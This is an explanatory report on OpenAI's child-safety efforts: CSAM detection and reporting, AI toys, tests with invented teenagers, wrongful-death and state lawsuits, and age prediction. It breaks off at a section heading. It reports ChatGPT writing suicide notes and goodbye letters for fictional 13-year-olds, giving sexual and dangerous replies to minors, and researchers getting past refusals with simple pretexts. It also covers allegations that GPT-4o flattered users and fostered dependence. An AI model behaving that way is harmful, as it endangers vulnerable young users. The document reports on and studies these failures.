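# OpenAI's Child Safety Team, Protections for Minors and Age Prediction

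## What does OpenAI's Child Safety team do about sexual abuse material?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has two child-protection tasks. One is to stop people from using its products to make, describe or trade child sexual abuse material. The other is to decide how ChatGPT should treat users who are minors. Lawsuits drew attention to this second task in 2025, and OpenAI now handles it partly by estimating users' ages. The two tasks involve different staff, laws and evidence.

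Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other content that sexually depicts a child, including AI-generated content. Companies in the United States report it through the CyberTipline to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

### The team

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's Child Safety team from a job advertisement. The first version of the *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* posting is dated 7 February 2024, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI forms a new team to study child safety* (2024) appeared the same day. February 2024 is therefore a better date for the team's first public appearance than January. The team itself may be somewhat older, because the advertisement describes a group that already had incidents and reviews to manage.

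OpenAI described the team's purpose as preventing misuse of AI "in ways harmful to underage populations", which covers misuse by anyone. TechCrunch understood the purpose more narrowly, as stopping children from misusing AI. The team's first recruit would review content that broke the rules, handle difficult cases and help the company work out how its policies applied to AI-generated material.

The job has since become more investigative. OpenAI's current *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* posting places the role in Intelligence & Investigations, the department that looks into misuse of OpenAI's products generally, and offers it in San Francisco, Dublin, London and Singapore as well as remotely. Reviewers look at CSAM and signs of grooming, record their evidence and reasons, and draft reports to NCMEC that then go through legal and operational checks. Their rota covers weekends. OpenAI's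 2026 *Abuse Investigator* posting describes a different job, tracking down users who try to exploit minors online or in person, especially those whom existing safeguards have missed. An advertisement for a *Child Safety Manager* called the investigations team "rapidly expanding".

OpenAI's Product Policy team, not its Child Safety team, writes the rules. In mid-2026 OpenAI hired John Buckley, who had worked on child safety at LEGO, Google and YouTube, to lead child safety policy on the Product Policy team, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*.

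### How a case runs

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a process that begins with hash matching. A program reduces an uploaded image to a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with fingerprints of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abuse. These fingerprints come from OpenAI's own child safety staff and from a library vetted by Thorn, a nonprofit that defends children from sexual abuse. In a letter to US senators, OpenAI said it also checks image uploads against the list from Take It Down, an NCMEC service through which people can register sexual images of themselves taken before they turned 18. Some business customers can get an exemption from that check under strict conditions.

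Hash matching only catches known images, so OpenAI has also used a classifier from Thorn that estimates how likely a new image is to be CSAM. Other classifiers check prompts and the conversation around them, since a user can break the rules in text alone.

A human expert reviews material only after a classifier has flagged it. If the reviewer finds CSAM, OpenAI bans the account and sends NCMEC a CyberTipline report. The company says it does this for every instance, whether the user uploaded the material or requested it. If there are signs that a child is still being abused, staff investigate further and file a supplemental report for priority handling. When a case arises in an app that another company built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. It cuts off developers who let a pattern of such cases persist. Investigators also watch for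 banned users who return under new accounts.

OpenAI announced a change to the first step of this process on 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, then account closure or a report to the authorities. The aim is deterrence. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of such warnings.

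It is not obvious how these escalating steps fit with the 2025 promise to ban and report users immediately. The warning is presumably for people whose searches fall short of a reportable request, but Newsroom America doesn't define this important distinction in its summary.

OpenAI released a new image classifier on the same day, built with NCMEC's help, which it offers free to organisations that it has vetted. In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The arithmetic hangs together: with roughly half the flags and the same number of finds, each flag is about twice as likely to be right. That spares reviewers a lot of disturbing and pointless work. Results from outside companies were more mixed. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72%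 of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, whereas at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. (A ban and a confirmed image are different yardsticks, so the two figures do not compare directly.)

The more important number is the share of abuse images the classifier misses. OpenAI (2026) took the unusual step of publishing a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlighted its most uncomfortable result. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real traffic, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. When people review only what software has flagged,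 an image missed at this stage will probably never be found.

Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI because, they say, no other developer publishes such figures and rival classifiers may be as bad or worse. The praise seems fair, though one of the colleagues, Camille François, is at ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier.

### What US law requires

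Under the federal statute 18 USC 2258A, US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this requirement to online enticement and child sex trafficking, and raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and willfully fail to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*.

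The statute does not require companies to search for abuse material. Hash matching is voluntary, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts only 78 companies that had chosen to use its list of 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any that year, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total. A company that scans nothing will find little and have little to report, so a high count may mean either that a service has many abusers or that it searches thoroughly.

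The law also limits how OpenAI can test its own defences. Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, so red-teaming a model (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses) with such material is illegal, even if the material is simulated. OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would legally protect responsible detection and reporting work.

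### What the reporting figures mean

| Period | CyberTipline reports from OpenAI | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the 2024 and 2025 figures, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest ones. That page shows only the most recent half-year, so figures for July to December 2025 are missing. The gap matters because OpenAI released its Sora video app that September.

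Part of the eightyfold rise in reports in one year seems to reflect a change in how OpenAI files them. In early 2024 each report covered more than three pieces of content on average; a year later the ratio was about one to one. Measured in pieces of content, the rise was still about 23-fold, but that does not necessarily mean there was 23 times as much abuse. ChatGPT gained users, more of OpenAI's products began accepting images, which allowed more uploads and more detections, and the company hired reviewers. OpenAI also says that it may file several reports about one user or one image, for instance when the same picture appears in different accounts, and that supplemental reports count towards the total. The later rise, 69% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, is much smaller, but the same cautions apply.

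The counts cannot show whether abuse grew. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) makes the same point that hotline figures in general depend on detection and reporting. They may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

The national figures are harder still to read. NCMEC received 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI. The AI-related count had been 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had been scanning training data, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest:

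- more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, without a text prompt
- more than 133,000 that gave too little information to show how AI was involved
- more than 30,000 attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt
- more than 12,000 finds in training data
- more than 7,000 cases of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM
- more than 3,000 involving other uses, such as exploitation through chat

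So finished AI-generated images are a small part of what companies report. The reports far more often concern existing material that someone has put into an AI product. OpenAI says this also happens on its own service, where users upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them.

Much of the confusion comes from a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, labelled "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn objected that companies tick it for quite different things: a new AI-made image, a text prompt, or an old photograph found in a training set. For half a year, press and politicians had assumed that 380,000 Amazon reports from early 2025 were about AI-made abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none involved AI-generated material. They were matches to known images, and many were false positives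 because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its system over several years to allow more detailed reports, but that it depends on what companies choose to tell it. Both points seem right, since a better form would have helped and Amazon could also have briefly explained its reports.

Pfefferkorn cites New York Times figures of 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. OpenAI sent about 75,000 of them, second to Amazon, which would be about seven in ten of the reports that did not come from Amazon. The totals don't show how many of OpenAI's reports involved newly generated images.

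There is one outside check on the quality of OpenAI's reports. NCMEC named twelve companies for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked the information needed to tell where the offence took place. The list includes the AI companies Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, but not OpenAI. Staying off the list is a low standard.

### Prevention before and after release

In April 2024 OpenAI signed up to "Safety by Design" principles, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Stability AI and others (OpenAI, 2024). The principles apply throughout a model's life and are meant to take effect earlier than reporting, which deals with abuse that someone has already attempted. Thorn led the initiative with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on technology's effects on society.

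During development, companies commit to stress-test their models, source training data responsibly, remove CSAM and other sexually exploitative material from it, and report what they confirm. The reasoning is that a model that has never learned from such images should be less able to produce them. Companies also commit to release a model only after evaluating it for child safety, to combat abusive content and conduct, and to encourage outside developers to take responsibility for their own products. To maintain safety, they commit to remove AI-generated abuse material that gets through and to fund research into better defences. The signatories who formed the working group also agreed to publish yearly progress updates.

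To safeguard images and video, OpenAI trains its models to refuse sexual content involving minors in every medium. Its usage policies forbid sexualising anyone under 18, including in fiction and role-play. It also checks prompts, scans uploads and uses classifiers that assess requests in context. OpenAI concedes that such systems "aren't foolproof", but does not give a failure rate for its image and video generators in that account. The ban on red-teaming with CSAM partly explains this, because the most direct test of whether a generator would produce the material is itself a crime.

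Smaller companies often have no such layers. ROOST tries to fill that gap with Coop, a free program that gives an organisation a queue where trained staff can review flagged content, a record of their decisions and a built-in way to report to NCMEC. OpenAI's new classifier plugs into Coop. OpenAI approves only organisations that can both review and report what the classifier flags, and without Coop a start-up with no safety team would have to build its own review and reporting systems. ROOST says the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that nobody has yet tested it on video. For developers who want other tools, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists hash databases and classifiers from NCMEC, Thorn, Google and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline.

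### The Child Safety Blueprint

In April 2026 OpenAI went beyond describing its own practice and proposed rules for others. *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), which the company calls its Child Safety Blueprint, makes three proposals.

OpenAI's first recommendation is that states update their criminal law. By August 2025, 45 states had already passed laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, so the definitions are mostly in place. The newer proposal is to make clear that attempts are also crimes, so that prosecutors can charge a person who deliberately prompts a model for CSAM even when the model refuses. OpenAI also wants a "safe harbor" that legally protects companies that detect, report or test for such material in good faith. This would let OpenAI do red-teaming that it cannot do now. It would also reduce the company's own legal exposure, although it would not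 cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

The second proposal is to improve reports. OpenAI asks providers to state who was involved, what the content was, where and when the events took place, and whether the material is AI-generated, suspected to be so, or of unknown origin. This is close to the detail that Pfefferkorn found missing. The blueprint also recommends grouping reports by user or incident instead of filing one for each file. OpenAI's own reports for the first half of 2026 averaged almost exactly one piece of content each, which suggests that it was not yet doing much grouping itself, though the number per report may have varied widely.

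The third is to build safeguards into AI systems from the start, such as spotting repeated attempts, refusing them, slowing the user down and sending serious cases to a person.

NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the effort. The attorneys general added that a voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments and the industry's willingness "to be held accountable against them". Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, criticized the plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), director Josh Golin called the plan "half-measures" and complained that it ignores the harm chatbots can do to children directly, including emotional dependence, sexual role-play with minors and suicide. Golin urged OpenAI to stop obstructing state bills that would hold it liable.

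This criticism is a little unfair to the blueprint, which is about sexual exploitation and does not claim to cover everything. It is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's priorities, because the blueprint mostly concerns crimes by users, where the company and prosecutors are on the same side, while Fairplay's list covers harms for which OpenAI itself might be held responsible.

### Toys built on OpenAI's models

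Toys involve both tasks, because a toy puts the model in front of small children under another company's name. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced a "strategic collaboration" with OpenAI in June 2025. Public Citizen's *AI During the Holiday* cites that announcement alongside the case that made AI toys notorious a few months later.

That case involved Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and three other toys in the autumn of 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI teddy bear crosses the line* recounts that the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It also explained how to light a match and, when prompted, talked at length about sex, including fetishes such as spanking.

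OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November. The company told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its ban on sexualising or endangering minors applies to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce" it. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) places the suspension after PIRG had reported the problem, which casts doubt on that claim. Scanning uploads for known images would not have caught the problem either, because it lay in the conversations a children's product was holding and nobody had uploaded anything illegal.

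FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*). FoloToy described the halt in sales as temporary. RJ Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, welcomed the withdrawal but called it "far from a systemic fix" because AI toys remained almost unregulated and shops still sold plenty of others.

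## What harm to teenagers has been shown or alleged?

The problems with Kumma involved an OpenAI model in another company's toy. With ChatGPT itself, the worry is mostly about teenagers, and the evidence of harm to them comes from outside tests, OpenAI's figures and lawsuits. The tests show how ChatGPT answers someone posing as a 13-year-old, but no real child took part. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how many people in crisis use ChatGPT. The lawsuits concern actual deaths, but the courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of them.

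### Tests with invented teenagers

In April 2025, TechCrunch journalists registered several ChatGPT accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and asked the chatbot to talk dirty to them. It refused only once, according to Preston and Lawler's (2025) summary in The Verge. In some cases it also encouraged the supposed minors, according to Mashable's *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty with ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI blamed a bug, said its policies forbid such replies to anyone under 18, and began deploying a fix.

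The test accounts already listed an age, so ChatGPT did not have to guess, yet its rule for minors still failed. So few accounts can't show how many real teenagers had received similar replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, published the best-known test that August. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts from each account. All three conversations produced dangerous advice, two of them within two minutes, and in one ChatGPT went on to write goodbye letters to the invented girl's family. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by giving a simple pretext.

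The researchers also sent the same 60 prompts, 20 times each, through OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their own programs to a model. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand and judged 638, or 53%, harmful. Nearly half of the harmful responses ended with an offer of a follow-up, such as a more personalised plan.

The 53% figure comes from the API, not from the teenagers' accounts, so it does not measure how ChatGPT treated a user registered as 13. The Center thought the API was, if anything, safer, because it gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of the 60 prompts, compared with 45 of 60 in the account conversations. That comparison is loose, since the API had 20 chances to give a harmful answer to each prompt, while researchers could press and improvise in the conversations. The prompts were also chosen to probe for harm, so 53% is not the share of dangerous replies in an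 ordinary teenager's chats. The prompts ranged from asking what "legal highs" are to requesting help in planning a death, so the figure combines failures of very different severity. The Center itself decided which answers were harmful, although a second researcher checked the coding.

Even one goodbye letter written for a 13-year-old is a serious failure, however rare such answers are. OpenAI replied that it was still working to improve how the chatbot handles such conversations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. PBS reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, safer than chatbots built to act as characters or romantic partners. It also reported that ChatGPT did not check ages or parental consent at the time. Users only had to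 enter a birth date that made them at least 13.

In September 2025 the Center ran another test, this time on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, using an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. ChatGPT still wrote fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diet plans when the researchers said the material was for a presentation. They reported the 20 worst responses through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. According to the Center's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, they had received one reply after two weeks, and it did not identify the report it was answering. The number of unanswered reports does not depend on how harm is defined. The test included only two conversations, which is too few to tell whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

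All of these tests predate today's protections, including parental controls, age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens. They are good evidence about the product teenagers were using in 2025 but much weaker evidence about the current one.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI gave a partial explanation on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and let it through.

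This weakness is worrying in a product that teenagers may confide in for months, but it doesn't explain every failure. The API half of *Fake Friend* apparently consisted of single prompts, so there was no long conversation to weaken the safeguards.

OpenAI said in the same post that it had trained ChatGPT towards one ideal behaviour for every user and only later added protections for those it knew to be under 18. It promised parental controls "soon" and was exploring trusted emergency contacts for teenagers, one-click access to emergency services and a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, although it might refer cases in which a user threatened someone else.

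A week later the company set out its plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations showing acute distress to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT can refer back to earlier chats, so its safeguards have to work across several conversations as well as within one.

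#### The estimate of suicidal conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put that at about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups overlap.

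To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and used a detection system to find them in real traffic. Rare events are hard to count this way because even an accurate detector will wrongly flag some ordinary conversations. For example, if 10 users in 10,000 discuss suicidal plans, and the detector finds all 10 but wrongly flags 5 others, the measured rate will be 0.15% instead of 0.10%. These numbers are hypothetical, since OpenAI did not publish its error rate. The detector may also miss people who never state their intentions openly, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improve.

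Even if OpenAI's 0.15% estimate were exact, it would not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. People already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is private and always available, and some may get help from it. Finding an effect would require a comparison, for instance between similar people who do and don't use ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't include one. It also isn't broken down by age. Multiplying 0.15% by the number of teenage users would be a guess, because teenagers may well differ from adults in how often they are in crisis and how they talk about it.

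The post also said that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped OpenAI retrain GPT-5 by writing ideal answers to difficult prompts, rating responses or advising on the guides used in the retraining. The retrained model was supposed to recognise distress sooner, calm a conversation down and direct the user to people who could help. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from it than from GPT-4o. An automated test scored the new model as compliant with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

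This looks like a real improvement, though OpenAI designed both the tests and the guidelines that the model had to meet. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so what counts as a good answer is still partly a matter of professional judgement. OpenAI also chose the test cases for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% does not show how often the model fails in everyday use.

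There seems to be no newer estimate of how common these conversations are. OpenAI's next substantial account, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), returns to the weakness in long chats. The company had started keeping "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consider in a later conversation. In OpenAI's own tests of long chats about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%, but the company did not give the starting rate, so the figure is hard to use.

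### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls the case the first wrongful-death suit against the company.

The parents mainly blame the design of GPT-4o, which they allege made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him specific help with suicide. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case lists the legal claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition.

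According to a widely repeated statistic from the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). The count alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions it, and a chatbot that writes longer messages than its user will mention almost anything more often. The count is stronger evidence that the danger was visible in the text and that OpenAI could have built a system to act on it.

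OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company argued that Adam had misused the product by violating its terms, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its safeguards. It also said that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The argument about consent is not very persuasive when ChatGPT never checked for it. The argument about Adam's history is more serious, because his parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference. The referrals to help are compatible with the parents' account, since OpenAI itself had said that ChatGPT might point to a hotline early in a conversation and fail later.

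### From one family to 33 cases

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The commission issued the orders to gather information for a study, and they are not accusations of wrongdoing. Five days later Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, alongside other parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. He said that a homework helper had become his son's confidant and then a "suicide coach".

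Fortune (2025) reported that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits in November on behalf of six adults and one 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, and that four of these seven people had died by suicide. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. Most of these cases involve adults, so the litigation as a whole concerns vulnerable users, only some of whom are minors.

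The same lawyers asked for one judge to manage their seven cases and the Raines' together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February 2026. With later additions, it covered twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine opposed it, perhaps because his case was older and the order paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. By December 2026, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

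If ChatGPT is a product rather than a service, the families can rely on strict liability. They would then have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. The defects they allege include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement and a tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI, however, calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

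Courts have ruled both ways on this question in social media cases. The nearest precedent on chatbots favours the families. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of another teenage boy, a federal judge in Florida treated the company's chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and it does not bind a court in California.

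OpenAI lost an early ruling in April 2026, when federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit that links ChatGPT to two deaths, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. That case involves adults, and the ruling lets it continue without finding OpenAI liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

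#### The Habib case

One of the newest cases, quite unlike Adam Raine's, is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the update that clinicians had helped shape. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and questions about faith. His father, Charbel Habib, alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The suit alleges that when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

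Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is the lawyers' account, and the lack of another known cause does not show that ChatGPT was responsible. Charbel Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word would trigger a classifier or worry most parents. If the allegations are accurate, the harm built up over messages that each looked harmless, and a filter for explicit talk of self-harm would have reacted late. The month after Mathias died, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are meant to address a similar problem.

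### The states' claim of deception

State attorneys general began by sending letters. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's corporate structure, told the company in a letter about the deaths that its safeguards had not worked. That December, a much larger group wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's assurance that it built ChatGPT with safety in mind, to which the state responds, "Not so." Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In a statement carried by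 WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, OpenAI said it has "industry leading" protections for minors and pointed to age prediction and parental controls.

Less than two weeks later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The states sought records on advertising, on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, on health data and on the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

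On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They also follow the approach that states had used against Meta, which settled with them that August. Oregon sued for $2.035 billion on 17 November, as its Department of Justice announced in *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

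In October, the states mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They say these claims include the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI gave its app. They also accuse the company of collecting and using children's data without proper consent and without taking reasonable steps to find out who was a child. A mother and her two children had made a similar complaint about data in a proposed class action the day before.

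The states have to prove something different from the Raines or the Habibs. A family that sues over a death has to connect ChatGPT to that death, and OpenAI can point to other possible causes in the person's life. A state that sues for deception mainly has to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, could therefore sue without a local victim. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports him saying that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the case.

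The difference also affects how useful the evidence is. *Fake Friend* cannot show why any particular teenager died, but a state can use it to argue that OpenAI had been warned of the problem but kept promising safety. OpenAI's admission about long conversations may help both sides, because it shows that the company knew about the weakness by August 2025 and told the public about it then.

Oregon's complaint covers ChatGPT for Teens as well as the 2025 version of ChatGPT. The state's lawyers say the newer version's safeguards are easy to bypass and that it did not alert parents when a teenager asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB about the Oregon suit. After the October suits, it said it would keep working with experts and build further safeguards.

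## How does ChatGPT decide that a user is a minor, and what changes then?

Many of the safeguards at issue in these lawsuits work only if OpenAI knows that a user is a teenager. For about three years, its rules on minimum age and parental consent relied on users' honesty, so they could protect only teenagers who gave their true birth date.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because nothing kept young children out. The service returned the next month after OpenAI met several conditions. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, these included a more visible privacy policy and a form for refusing the use of personal data in training. OpenAI also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and the Garante told it to plan proper age checks. In December 2024, the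 Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, in part over the lack of age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court appears to have annulled the fine in March 2026.

### Estimating age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI does not say in either document how much each signal counts.

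ChatGPT can apply teen protections to someone who entered an adult's birth date, because the stated age is only one signal. Estimates also change over time, so an account may switch to the teen version after months in the adult one. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information.

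Adults who are given the teen limits by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once an adult's age is confirmed, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. Adults who don't want to go through Persona can generally keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits.

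Italy is stricter here too, since Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. Console & PC Gaming cited an earlier version of the help page under which Italians lost certain features if they didn't verify within 60 days of a prompt. The current version says only that some users may see a notice with a deadline.

In January OpenAI promised age prediction for the European Union "in the coming weeks". It still wasn't available there in April, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), notes from a meeting with European online-safety organisations. OpenAI also promised it "soon" in *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*. The help page now lists no exception for the EU, which is weak evidence that the rollout has happened.

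### How often is the estimate wrong?

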